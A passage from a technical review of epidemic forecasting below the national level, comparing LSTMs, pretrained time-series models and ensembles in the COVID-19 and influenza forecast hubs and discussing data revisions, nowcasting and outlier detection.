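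The baseline never predicts a change, yet it scored better than most teams while cases were rising or falling because its prediction intervals were wider. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases this week and 1,450 next week. The baseline forecasts 1,000, with a 95% interval from 500 to 1,500. A team correctly expects a rise and forecasts 1,100, with a 95% interval from 1,000 to 1,200. Using only this interval, the weighted interval score, where lower is better, is 167 for the baseline and 287 for the team. The team's median was closer, but the score penalizes it heavily because 1,450 is far outside its narrow interval. Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub's ensemble beat the baseline in all four phases.

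Irregular reporting doesn't seem to explain these failures. Lopez and colleagues repeated their state-level analysis without the weeks whose counts were later revised, and again without weeks that contained outliers, and the results barely changed. This suggests that a turn in an epidemic would have been hard to forecast even with clean data, though it isn't quite proof, because teams had still fitted their models to the faulty data.

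### Whether small areas were harder to forecast

Scores measured in cases are larger where there are more cases, so Lopez and colleagues compared each model with the baseline for the same places. Most teams' relative scores got worse from the nation to the states and from large counties to small ones. Three teams had the opposite pattern, one had no pattern, and the ensemble's score was about the same at every scale. The ensemble and LNQ-ens1 beat the baseline even in small counties. A model from Los Alamos National Laboratory beat the baseline for the nation and the states but did worse than it in smaller counties.

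Accuracy was usually lower in smaller areas, but this wasn't inevitable. Lopez and colleagues think that chance plays a larger part in small places and that models may need to allow for it explicitly. But chance alone shouldn't make a model lose to the baseline, because it affects the baseline too. If a county's true average is steady and its counts vary independently around it, repeating last week's count gives a typical error about 40% larger than forecasting the average. A model that smooths the counts should therefore have an advantage in small counties. Many models had no such advantage, and a likely reason is that their forecast ranges were too narrow for such noisy counts.

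Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, studied 36 county models over a longer period, from July 2020 to October 2022. They also found larger errors in less urban counties and in those with larger shares of some racial and ethnic minorities. But they measured error per resident, and cases per resident vary more by chance in small counties, so even a perfect model would look worse there. The comparison with the baseline is better evidence about the models' skill.

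Few teams tried to forecast counties. *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases* (Zhang-James, Hess and colleagues, 2021) found county forecasts from only 12 teams in November 2020, counting the hub's own ensemble, although more than 50 teams were taking part. Most of those teams did not use LSTMs. The preference for larger areas was therefore not specific to LSTMs, and neural networks' need for data can explain only part of it.

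### Why deaths were easier

Death forecasts were more reliable than case forecasts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covered 28 models over 79 weeks, for the nation and 54 states and other jurisdictions. The ensemble predicted deaths more accurately than every model that contributed to it, whereas LNQ-ens1 did better than the ensemble on most measures for cases. Lopez and colleagues also report that most death models beat the baseline and that the ensemble's intervals had better coverage for deaths.

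The most likely explanation is that deaths follow cases by several weeks. Of the 28 death models, 24 used case counts as an input, which gave them an early signal. Case forecasters had nothing comparable, since extra sources such as internet searches had helped only modestly and results with wastewater were mixed. Switching to another kind of network would not have supplied the missing information. However, a warning about deaths arrives too late to prevent many of the infections.

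### Recurrent networks in the hub

Chharia and colleagues describe the methods behind 43 of the hub's case models, including the hub's own baseline and ensembles. Only one of them was a recurrent network on its own, and it used GRUs, the simplified variant of the LSTM. Three more were ensembles with an LSTM among their parts:

| Entry | Part played by a recurrent network |
|---|---|
| UpstateSU-GRU | The whole model |
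| UVA-Ensemble | An LSTM with movement data, combined with an autoregressive model and a compartmental model |
| MIT-Cassandra | A bidirectional LSTM, one of four models |
| Caltech CS156 | Three kinds of LSTM among 14 models |

The list leaves out Facebook's recurrent network for counties, which mostly did worse than persistence. Even so, recurrent networks were rare in the hub, while the LSTM was the most common deep learning model in the published literature.

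Zhang-James and colleagues developed UpstateSU-GRU at the State University of New York. One GRU network processes the past 90 days of a county's cases, deaths, movement data and estimated reproduction numbers, and another forecasts the next 30 days. The model also uses 28 facts about each county, such as population density and rates of chronic disease. The team tried input windows of 60, 90 and 120 days, and 90 worked best. That window is far longer than the five days common in national studies, and long enough for the gates to be useful.

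The team compared the model with nine entries in the hub, including the ensemble, on two dates in November 2020 and judged it as good as or better than most of them, especially at short horizons. The comparison was retrospective, like that of COVID-LSTM, because the team had not submitted the model's forecasts on those dates. The model joined the ensemble only in January 2021. The team reported a correlation of 0.98 between the first day's forecasts and the reported cases across counties, but any forecast that reflects county size will correlate strongly with the outcome, because large counties have many more cases than small ones.

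Neither evaluation gives UpstateSU-GRU's live ranking in its text. The results for the other entries do not favour recurrent networks. Six models beat the baseline for both the nation and the states, and none is described as using an LSTM or a GRU. Two of them were the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1. The other four were a regression-based model from the University of Southern California, the Los Alamos model of growth rates, a compartmental model from Columbia University, and a Microsoft model that combined a deep network with disease equations. UVA-Ensemble, which contained an LSTM, was evaluated but was not among the six. Chharia and colleagues found that it was the only ensemble to do worse than the no-change forecast in the winter wave of 2020–21.

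The success of LNQ-ens1 can't be clearly credited to any one method either, because it combined two sets of boosted trees with a neural network, and its developers chose the weights by hand each week. They stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The relative score allows for missing weeks, but the coverage figures may make the model look better than it was because they leave out two of the hardest periods to forecast.

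### Why so few LSTMs reached the hub

No one seems to have asked the developers of LSTMs why they stayed away from the hub, so the reasons have to be inferred. Geography must be part of the explanation. The hub covered only the United States, and many of the published LSTMs made forecasts for India, Egypt, Malaysia and other countries, so their developers had no reason to take part.

The hub's requirements also differed greatly from a journal's. A typical national LSTM produced one number for the next day. To qualify for the evaluation of state forecasts, a team had to submit seven quantiles at four horizons for at least 50 places, or at least 1,400 numbers a week, in at least half of the weeks. A researcher could publish an LSTM after running it once on old data, but a hub team had to keep its model working as data sources changed and new variants spread. Lopez and colleagues cite a review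 which found that half of published COVID-19 models included no uncertainty ranges and about a quarter included no evaluation of performance.

Teams with a working LSTM also had good reason to combine it with other models, as those at Virginia, MIT and Caltech did. Networks trained on a short history can fail unpredictably, and an ensemble limits the effect of those failures. LSTMs therefore appear less often in the record than they were used, because some were part of models with other labels.

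Forecasters still had little past data to train on after the emergency. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, had effectively two seasons of data for predicting hospital admissions for influenza and COVID-19 by state, because the pandemic had made the first two seasons in the records abnormal. Two years of weekly data for 50 states make about 5,200 observations, half the number of weights in a one-layer LSTM with 50 units. With so little data, and with incomplete first reports for each week, a simpler model is an understandable choice.

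### After the county case counts ended

Johns Hopkins stopped updating its case data on 10 March 2023, which ended the daily county file that most of the US studies had used. The CDC stopped collecting total case counts from the states in May, when the federal public health emergency ended. By then, many people were testing at home or not at all, so reported cases no longer tracked infections well. The CDC now lists the hub's ensemble forecasts of cases and deaths as archived.

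Hospital admissions became the main target, but the public forecasts of them are for states and the nation. This change removed the thousands of parallel county series that had made pooled training attractive. A network trained on states has about one-sixtieth as many series.

The new data are also irregular. Hospitals did not have to report admissions between May and October 2024. According to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), in 30 states, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the first week of November 2026. That week's ensemble combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups. It forecast between 8,300 and 34,400 national influenza admissions for the week ending 28 November, a fourfold range less than three weeks ahead. None of the 46 models has "LSTM" or "recurrent" in its name, although names are a poor guide to what a model contains.

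CDC acknowledged in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) that forecast accuracy had again declined when admissions were changing quickly.

A newer target is the share of emergency department visits that are due to influenza. Fewer groups forecast it, and CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) lists only seven in late May. But a share has an advantage over a count when reporting is incomplete. If an area has 2,000 emergency visits and 100 are for influenza, the share is 5%. If hospitals with half the visits fail to report, the count drops to about 50, but the share stays near 5% as long as the missing hospitals are similar to the rest.

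### Forecasts for metropolitan areas

The same data have made live forecasts below the state level possible again. The *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools* (2026), from MADMC, a modelling centre at the University of Minnesota, lists three public sources of influenza forecasts as of March.

| Source | What it forecasts | Areas | Furthest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight, run by the CDC | Hospital admissions | Nation, states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico | 2 weeks |
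| RespiLens, a website that displays forecasts | Admissions and share of emergency visits | The same, plus some metropolitan areas | 3 weeks |
| Flu MetroCast | Share of emergency visits | Some states and metropolitan areas | 3 weeks |

Flu MetroCast is the closest successor to the county forecasts. epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines* set out weekly submissions from November 2025 to May 2026, again as quantiles that the hub combines into an ensemble. Most of its areas are health service areas, which are single counties or groups of counties whose residents tend to use the same hospitals. At the start of the season, these were in 11 states, from Maine to Utah. The hub also covered seven regions of North Carolina and, with a slightly different measure, New York City. Grouping counties reduces the noise from small counts, but it means no rural county gets its own forecast.

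The organisers planned to test where local forecasts are most useful. *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* (2026) gives an early answer from 173 health service areas with more than 250,000 people each. The researchers used gradient boosting to forecast each area's share of emergency visits, once with local data and once with state data alone.

| Horizon | Areas where the local forecast was better | Average reduction in weighted interval score |
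|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 98.8% | 39.2% |
| 2 weeks | 90.8% | 19.6% |
| 3 weeks | 78.6% | 11.4% |

Local data helped most in areas that made up a small share of their state's population, where the state figure mainly reflects other places. The benefit shrank quickly as the forecast horizon grew, and at three weeks ahead the state data gave the better forecast in about a fifth of the areas.

This is consistent with the finding that small areas were harder to forecast. Lopez and colleagues measured how much models improved on persistence in places of different sizes, whereas the influenza study compared two forecasts for the same place. A city can be harder to forecast than its state and still get a better forecast from a model that uses the city's own data. But all 173 areas are large, so the result may not hold for the four-fifths of US counties with fewer than about 93,000 people.

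## How the LSTM compares with newer models in tests of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, forecasters could use pretrained time-series models to get around the shortage of data that had hampered LSTMs in 2020. These models have learned from a large collection of series, most of them unrelated to disease, and can forecast a new series without further training. In the broadest recent comparison, two pretrained models easily beat an LSTM, but the LSTM ran on default settings that seem to have suited it badly. In a study of regional influenza, researchers trained the LSTM more carefully, and it came close to the best single models.

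### How transformers and pretrained models forecast

An LSTM reads one week after another, so anything it learns at the start of the window has to survive every later step. A transformer compares all parts of the window directly, by a calculation called attention. It gives each part $j$ a score $s_j$ for its relevance to the part it is working on, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

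$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If three parts of the window score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then uses these weights to average what it has computed about each part, so the first part counts for two-thirds of the average even if it is a year old.

PatchTST, a transformer designed for time series, works with patches of several weeks because a single weekly figure means little on its own. In their study of regional influenza, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) used a one-year window and 16-week patches that started eight weeks apart. PatchTST turns each patch into a list of numbers, uses attention to compare the patches, and forecasts all four weeks at once. It applies the same weights to every region, so it relies on pooled training, as COVID-LSTM did.

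Chronos, a family of pretrained models from Amazon, was first built like a language model. The original version rescales a series and sorts its values into bins, so that each week becomes a token, like a word in a sentence. It forecasts by predicting the next token, adding it to the series and repeating. Binning loses some precision. With a scale of 200 cases and bins 0.1 wide, for example, 205 and 215 cases would become the same token, though the real bins are much narrower. Chronos-2, released in 2025, can also use attention to compare several related series. Google's TimesFM works with patches and was trained on both real and synthetic series.

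Pretrained models can be recurrent networks as well as transformers. Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, helped develop TiRex, a 2025 pretrained model built from an extended form of the LSTM. None of the recent epidemic benchmarks described below includes TiRex, so their comparisons of pretrained models with LSTMs also compare transformers with recurrent networks.

### An LSTM with default settings

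In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models on 40 public datasets, including 21 on COVID-19 and nine on dengue. One dataset covers European countries, and most of the others cover states, provinces or similar areas, down to the 107 provinces of Italy. The series have between 60 and 2,088 time steps.

The main measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's average error by the average change from one step to the next in the training data:

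$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=N+1}^{N+h}|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Here, $N$ is the number of training steps and $h$ is the number of steps forecast. If a province's weekly count changes by an average of 50 cases and the forecasts miss by an average of 40, the MASE is 0.8. Unlike MAPE, MASE can be calculated when some weeks have no cases.

Panja and colleagues ranked the models on each dataset from 1 (best) to 15. The short horizon was 7 days, 4 weeks or 6 months, depending on how often the data came, and the medium horizon was twice that.

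| Model | Average rank, short horizon | Average rank, medium horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.04 | 2.45 |
| TimesFM | 2.43 | 2.51 |
| KAN, a network that learns a curve for each connection | 5.66 | 6.21 |
| Random forest | 6.04 | 6.28 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 6.28 | 5.47 |
| DeepAR | 9.26 | 9.24 |
| LSTM | 9.35 | 9.09 |
| Transformer trained only on the dataset | 10.22 | 10.31 |
| Naive baseline | 10.29 | 10.56 |

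TimesFM had the best average rank, 2.21, at the long horizon (up to 30 days, 12 weeks or 24 months). The transformer without pretraining ranked below the LSTM, so attention alone doesn't explain the success of the pretrained models.

The LSTM's results varied enormously. At the short horizon, it matched TimesFM on chickenpox in Hungary, with a MASE of 1.14, and beat both pretrained models on COVID-19 in the European countries (0.99 against 1.21 and 1.23). But on COVID-19 in Indian states, its MASE was 547, compared with 0.24 for TimesFM.

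The Indian result looks like a failure of training. The LSTM missed by an average of 1.1 million cases per state, which is about the number each state had recorded by the end of October 2021. The Indian series must therefore be cumulative, and the LSTM must have forecast almost zero. Three other networks with quite different designs had nearly the same error. On tuberculosis in Chinese provinces, which averaged about 2,000 cases a month, the LSTM had a symmetric percentage error of 199.9%. The maximum is 200%, which a forecast of zero produces whenever there are cases.

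The likely cause is that the networks received raw counts. An LSTM's hidden state contains only values between −1 and 1, so its final layer needs huge weights to produce a figure in the thousands or millions, and Panja and colleagues allowed only 50 passes through the data to learn them. Decision trees do not have this problem, and pretrained models rescale each series themselves. Panja and colleagues left almost all settings at their software's defaults and acknowledge that tuning could improve the results. The improvement might be very large for the LSTM.

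The naive baseline is also suspect, because its results don't look like those of a persistence forecast, which repeats the last value. India was reporting about 14,000 new cases a day at the time, so repeating the last cumulative total for a week would have missed by about 1,800 cases per state on average. The baseline's error was 636,000, about what forecasting the average of all past values would have produced. The LSTM's slightly better rank is therefore not evidence that it could beat a persistence forecast.

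### Short series with many zeros

Datasets with few time steps and many zeros most resemble the data from a small county. Panja and colleagues found that the pretrained models led less consistently on these datasets, mainly because of one, COVID-19 in Chile, which has 97 days and 71% zeros. DeepAR, which is built from LSTM units, had the lowest short-horizon MASE at 1.13, compared with 1.31 for Chronos-2, 1.83 for TimesFM and 2.03 for the plain LSTM.

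Neither many zeros nor a short series was enough on its own to cancel the pretrained models' advantage. The Chinese COVID-19 data have even more zeros (75%) but cover 320 days, and both pretrained models scored about 0.3 on them, compared with 0.96 for the LSTM. With only 60 months of data on tuberculosis in China, Chronos-2 had the lowest error of all 15 models at the short horizon. Many zeros and a short series together may be harder, but one dataset is too little to establish that.

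The benchmark has other gaps for local forecasting: it scores only single-number forecasts and doesn't model the spread of disease between neighbouring areas. The published error formula covers one stretch at the end of each series. For many of the COVID-19 datasets, that stretch was in 2023 or 2024, when cases were low, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model would forecast a new wave. All the data are also public and end by May 2024, so a pretrained model's training data could have included some of them. This is a greater concern for TimesFM than for Chronos-2, which was trained mainly on synthetic series. Panja and colleagues don't mention this risk among the limitations they list.

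### An LSTM trained on twenty years of influenza

Jafari and colleagues tested the LSTM under better conditions. They forecast the percentage of clinic visits for influenza-like illness in ten multi-state US regions, with about 1,000 weeks of data per region. They rescaled each region's series by its own median and spread, and used only the figures available on each forecast date. The LSTM's two input layers have 128 units each and about 198,000 weights in total, or roughly 20 per observation.

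The next table gives the mean squared error for later weeks in the same regions. The "direct" LSTM forecasts all four weeks at once, while the "iterative" one feeds its predictions back in as inputs.

| Model | Average over 4 weeks | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues' mixture of models | 0.382 | 0.118 | 0.627 |
| PatchTST, first trained on hospital admissions | 0.412 | 0.124 | 0.678 |
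| PatchTST | 0.439 | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| LSTM, direct | 0.449 | 0.145 | 0.735 |
| LSTM, iterative | 0.478 | 0.121 | 0.829 |
| Best version of Chronos | 0.683 | 0.151 | 1.247 |
| ARIMA | 0.962 | 0.145 | 1.981 |

Squared errors exaggerate the differences between the models. In terms of square roots, PatchTST's typical error was only 1% lower than the direct LSTM's, the mixture's was 8% lower, and Chronos's was 23% higher. The mixture learns how to combine the forecasts of several networks, and its gain over the LSTM was about what one might expect from an ensemble.

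The ARIMA model was very simple, using one past value and no differencing, so its poor result is weak evidence of what a well-chosen ARIMA could do. The table has no persistence baseline.

PatchTST did improve after pretraining on hospital admissions, on a large collection of mostly business series, and even on Californian road traffic. The benefit was small, with the typical error falling by about 3% after pretraining on hospital admissions and 2% after pretraining on traffic.

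The LSTM did better still where data were scarce. Jafari and colleagues had only about three years of data on influenza hospital admissions. When models could use only past admissions, the best was an LSTM with just a few units. Its typical error was 15% lower than PatchTST's and 11% lower than the larger LSTM's. Three seasons allow little testing, but the result fits the argument about weights and data. A forecaster with a short local series may do better with a smaller LSTM than with a different model.

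### Why the two studies disagree

Chronos came first or second on average in *EpiCastBench* but did poorly on regional influenza. One reason is that *EpiCastBench* tested Chronos-2, while Jafari and colleagues tested the older Chronos-T5 and Chronos-Bolt on influenza. The older models were nearly as good as the LSTM one week ahead but fell behind when forecasting further ahead, and errors may have built up as their forecasts were fed back in as input.

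The LSTM also had the advantage of being trained on many seasons of influenza data from the same ten regions. Chronos received 52 weeks of data for each forecast and had no other information about the disease, so its input covered at most one previous season. Long histories helped in this study. In a separate six-month test, increasing the training data from three years to twenty reduced the typical error of one transformer by 14%.

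*EpiCastBench* shows that a long history doesn't guarantee that an LSTM will beat a pretrained model. One of its datasets almost certainly covers the same ten influenza regions, with 1,200 weeks of counts from 1997 to 2020. The LSTM's short-horizon MASE there was 7.5, compared with 3.5 for the naive baseline and 1.2 for each pretrained model. Its symmetric percentage error of 180% suggests that its forecasts were only about a twentieth of the true counts. Scaling and training settings therefore probably explain more of the LSTM's low ranking than short series do.

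A well-trained LSTM might still have done worse than Chronos-2. Neither study compares the two, and Chronos-2 also beat boosted trees, which do not depend on scaling. That is good evidence that pretraining helps.

### New places and new outbreaks

A health department that has just started to collect data needs a model that works in places it was not trained on. Jafari and colleagues tested this by withholding whole regions from training. The LSTM's average squared error rose from 0.449 to 0.609, while PatchTST's barely changed, at 0.449. The LSTM's typical error was therefore 16% higher than PatchTST's.

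This may be partly because PatchTST subtracts the last value of each input window from the whole window and divides the result by the window's spread, which makes inputs from a region with unusually high rates more like the data the model was trained on. Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because iTransformer, another transformer that rescales its input windows, did worse than the LSTM in withheld regions one week ahead. With only ten regions, the result could also depend on which ones the researchers withheld.

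In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested models on outbreaks that were new to the models. They divided more than a century of records from countries and US states into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases. Most of the outbreaks lasted 8 to 52 weeks. They trained the networks on 60% of the outbreaks, used 20% to tune the window length and other settings, and tested the forecasts on the remaining 20%. ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS) used only the data from the current outbreak so far. The table shows the weighted interval score divided by the true count.

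| Model | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average over 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| N-HiTS, a feedforward network that works at several time scales | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary feedforward network | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| GRU | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| LSTM | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Plain recurrent network | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| ETS | 4.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |

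The LSTM again ranked in the middle, this time after some tuning. It did worse than the two statistical methods one week ahead but better four weeks ahead. An ordinary feedforward network beat it at every horizon, much as in the 2001 test by the LSTM's developers. The LSTM's gates reduced the score by only 8% compared with a plain recurrent network. One of the two best models, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, contains an LSTM, so recurrent layers can still be useful as components.

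The ranking depended on the stage of the outbreak. Before the peak, when a forecast is most useful, ETS did best, although it used no data from other outbreaks.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to the training and test sets at random, so a network could train on a measles wave in one state and then forecast the same wave in a neighboring state. Second, a score of 3.3 means that the average penalty was more than three times the true count, even though the best models' median forecasts missed by only about 60%. The formula printed in the paper gives far more weight to outcomes outside the forecast range than the standard score does. If the code uses the same formula, the scores mainly measure how often outcomes fell outside that range.

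Adiga and colleagues had county data for COVID-19 but left them out because such data are "often sparse and noisy due to low case counts", though they plan to include them later. Adiga had also worked on the 2020 county forecasts by Wang and colleagues, so the decision was not due to unfamiliarity with such data. The group's explanation supports the idea that noisy counts can keep researchers away from small areas. But they were building a benchmark in 2026 and wanted to extract clean outbreaks, so their reason doesn't show why others chose whole countries six years earlier.

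### Software that chooses the model

Since no model was best everywhere, a forecaster might let software choose one for each series. In *EpiGuard*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model gathers official disease data and plans the analysis. If there is enough history, the system runs more than 30 forecasting models, including an LSTM, PatchTST and Chronos-2, and picks the one with the lowest squared error on the most recent weeks.

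Wei and colleagues tested the system on five Chinese series, which track the share of tests positive for respiratory infections, and ten US series of case counts. For forecasts up to four weeks ahead, its MASE (lower is better) was 1.38 in China and 0.90 in the US, better than seven other automated systems. But choosing a model for each series added little. In China, the pretrained model Toto 2.0 scored 1.34 when used for every series. In the US, the best single model, Moirai 2.0, scored 0.92. Choosing a model by its results over a few recent weeks is unreliable because it can do well by luck. The paper doesn't report a separate score for the LSTM or how often the system chose it.

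A second experiment is more relevant to places with few cases. Wei and colleagues tried to predict whether a disease would return to US states that had reported no cases for several weeks. A run of zeros contains little information. Adding the disease's activity in the rest of the country improved their accuracy measure by 16%, and adding flight connections as well raised the improvement to 25%. Oklahoma, for example, had gone 74 weeks without measles before it reported new cases, while three states with strong flight links to it had reported some in the preceding month. A model that used only Oklahoma's own series would have lacked this information, however well pretrained it was.

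### Software that writes the model

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a language model to write the forecasting program. Their system, developed at Google, runs each program, scores its forecasts and prompts the language model to improve the code. A search procedure picks the next version to improve, usually one with a high score but sometimes one it has explored less, so the system can abandon a line of work that has stopped improving. Gains usually levelled off after 300 to 1,000 versions.

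They tested it on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, the system optimised a model on the preceding six weeks. Its average weighted interval score was 26, about 10% better than the official hub ensemble's 29. The comparison was retrospective and used data as they stood on 1 May 2025, so the system may have benefited from corrections that the hub's teams did not have.

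The system also rebuilt eight of the teams' methods from short public descriptions, and six of the new versions did better than the originals. It then combined pairs of methods into 26 hybrids, 11 of which beat both of the methods they combined. In a three-week test, 14 of the programs it produced beat the ensemble.

The results did not favor the LSTM. The two methods that appeared most often in the successful hybrids were a seasonal average of past years and a pooled autoregressive model with six past values. On a general forecasting benchmark, where the system could choose any method for each dataset, it mostly chose boosted trees and combinations of simpler models. The search selects methods that score well after a quick run, which may put networks that need long training at a disadvantage. But reputation and publication played no part in its choices, and it tended to choose the kinds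 of simple method that had often done well in county forecasts.

Better language models write better forecasting programs. On an influenza task, the best program written with Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error score 22% lower than the best one written with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both were scored on the same data that had guided the search.

Live forecasts are a stricter test. According to Google Research, the team began submitting weekly influenza forecasts for every US state to the CDC's challenge in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

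## What forecasting below the national level requires

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, report that a revised version of Google's system led the live forecast rankings for all three diseases in the 2025–26 season. But they found that the system's earlier 11% lead over the hub's ensemble, in the test on past data, came almost entirely from corrected counts that the hub's teams did not have at the time. Anyone who tests a county model on past data can make the same mistake, so a system for small areas has to start by storing the counts as they were available on each date.

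### Keeping every version of the data

Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts in Google's test by how much the last available count later changed. A relative score below 1 means Google's system did better than the ensemble.

| Later change in the last available count | Share of forecasts | Relative weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
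| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The system's lead over the ensemble was largest where the admissions count was revised most, and it had no lead where the count hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week account for 20% of the lead. The 8% advantage for revisions of 1–5% looks large for such small corrections, so some of the gain may have been real. But when Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by the size of the revision in admissions instead of as a percentage, the system was only 2% better than the ensemble across all forecasts with a revision of ten or fewer, which made up 61% of the total.

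*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* measured the same effect on COVID-19 cases in 306 US hospital regions, which are groups of counties that rely on the same hospitals. Using final data made the models look up to 10% more accurate than they were with the data available at the time, and it also changed their ranking. Two indicators based on insurance claims seemed equally useful with final data, but one did better with the original data because it needed smaller corrections.

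Corrected data can also hide the problems that a live model has to handle. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) give an example from Ohio in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The state's data of 15 February 2021 contained a large spike in deaths, which was gone a week later because the deaths had been moved to earlier dates. Someone who downloads the series today can't see how badly a model would have reacted to the spike.

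Because case counts can be revised after they are first reported, testing a forecast fairly requires a saved copy of each day's data file. Each count then has two dates, the week it describes and the day of the file. Suppose a county first reports 40 cases for a week, then raises the figure to 52 a week later and to 55 the week after that. A test of a forecast made between the two corrections should give the model 52, the figure available at the time.

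Even with such an archive, the training data can differ from the data used to make the forecast. If a forecaster trains a model on the file of 1 December, the last week in most training windows has already been corrected, but the newest week, on which the forecast depends, has not. If first reports are usually 25% too low, the model will treat every new count as a decline. The forecaster can avoid this by filling each training window with the counts as they stood at the end of that window, and pairing it with the latest version of the count to be predicted.

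*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes an archive whose "as of" feature returns the data that were available on a past date. The archive's developers used it to build the state and county forecasts they sent to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The hub kept a simpler record. According to its *Data anomalies* (2021), a script ran about once a week and listed every revised count, down to the county level, with its original value and the date of the change. A health department could keep a similar log at almost no cost.

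### Estimating the final counts

A forecaster can use a record of past revisions to estimate the final values of the newest counts, which epidemiologists call nowcasting. If first reports usually contain 60% of the eventual cases, a first report of 30 suggests a final count of 50. A first report of 3 suggests 5, but anything from 3 to 9 would be unsurprising, so a forecast for a small county needs a range as well as a corrected number.

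*An application of nowcasting methods* compared methods on norovirus cases in England and found that correcting the incomplete counts for the latest days worked better than discarding them and forecasting from the last complete day. The benefit depended on how consistently laboratories reported. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025) use past revisions to forecast a range for the final value, for both counts and percentages. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) say that public health agencies still make little use of nowcasting because the methods are complex and poorly documented, so they developed a family of baseline methods.

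Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021), in *Back2Future*, went further and built a network that corrects other models' forecasts. They first collected weekly versions of 21 series, such as deaths, tests and movement data, for all 50 US states. They measured the error in a count by its distance from the final value:

$$\text{error} = \frac{|\text{current value} - \text{final value}|}{\text{final value}}$$

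If successive files give 223, 236, 236 and finally 404 for the same count, the third value has an error of 168/404, or 42%. The average error of the first report was above 32% for half of the series, but only about 5% for death counts, which took around three weeks to settle.

The network has two recurrent parts, both built from GRUs. One processes the revisions to all the series and uses a graph to link series that have changed in similar ways. The other processes past forecasts from the model being corrected, along with the first and revised counts of deaths. Together they produce a number $\gamma$ between −1 and 1, and the network multiplies the forecast by $1+\gamma$. If the original forecast is 200 deaths and $\gamma$ is 0.05, the corrected forecast is 210.

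The table shows how much the corrections reduced the mean absolute error of forecasts of weekly deaths by state from January to June 2021.

| Corrected model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepCOVID | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| YYG compartmental model | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| University of Massachusetts compartmental model | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Carnegie Mellon autoregressive model | 7.5% | 5.7% |

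Simpler correction networks that ignored past revisions made nearly all the forecasts worse, which suggests that the revisions contained useful information. For COVID-19, however, Kamarthi and colleagues tested the network only on deaths by state. The developers of the hospital-region models describe revisions to case counts as frequent and unpredictable. A network can learn that reports are always a few days late, but not when a laboratory will find old results.

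### Finding errors in the data

One-off errors in the data can go uncorrected for weeks. In the hospital region that includes Charlotte, North Carolina, a false spike in cases stayed in the published data until a major correction on 19 October 2020. A model run in the meantime would have started from the wrong level of cases.

The hub's software for finding such errors was not consistently better than human judgement, so each week two people separately checked every state's data, and the hub merged their lists. The hub did not do this for counties.

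Software can reduce the number of counties that people have to check. For their evaluation of the hub, Lopez and colleagues ran three algorithms that each estimate an expected range from 21 days of data, and treated a count as an outlier if it fell outside at least two of the three ranges. They flagged 686 of 27,489 combinations of state and week, or 2.5%. At the same rate, people would have about 80 counties to check each week, although noisier counts would probably raise that number.

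The threshold for flagging a rise in cases has to depend on the expected count. A county that averages four cases a week will record eight or more by chance about one week in 20, while a county that averages 400 will almost never reach 800 by chance. A rule that flags every doubling would therefore produce frequent false alarms in small counties.

*Comparing and Integrating US COVID-19 Data from Multiple Sources with Anomaly Detection* (2020) recommends setting a high threshold for outliers and reviewing each one. If a forecaster removes a genuine peak, the history looks smoother than it was and the forecast ranges become too narrow. When the health department confirms a backlog, the forecaster can move the cases to the weeks in which people were tested. If those dates are unknown, it is safer to mark the week as missing than to guess. A map also helps, because when every county in a state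 drops to zero at once, as in Nebraska in 2021, the cause is almost certainly in the reporting.

### A distribution suited to counts

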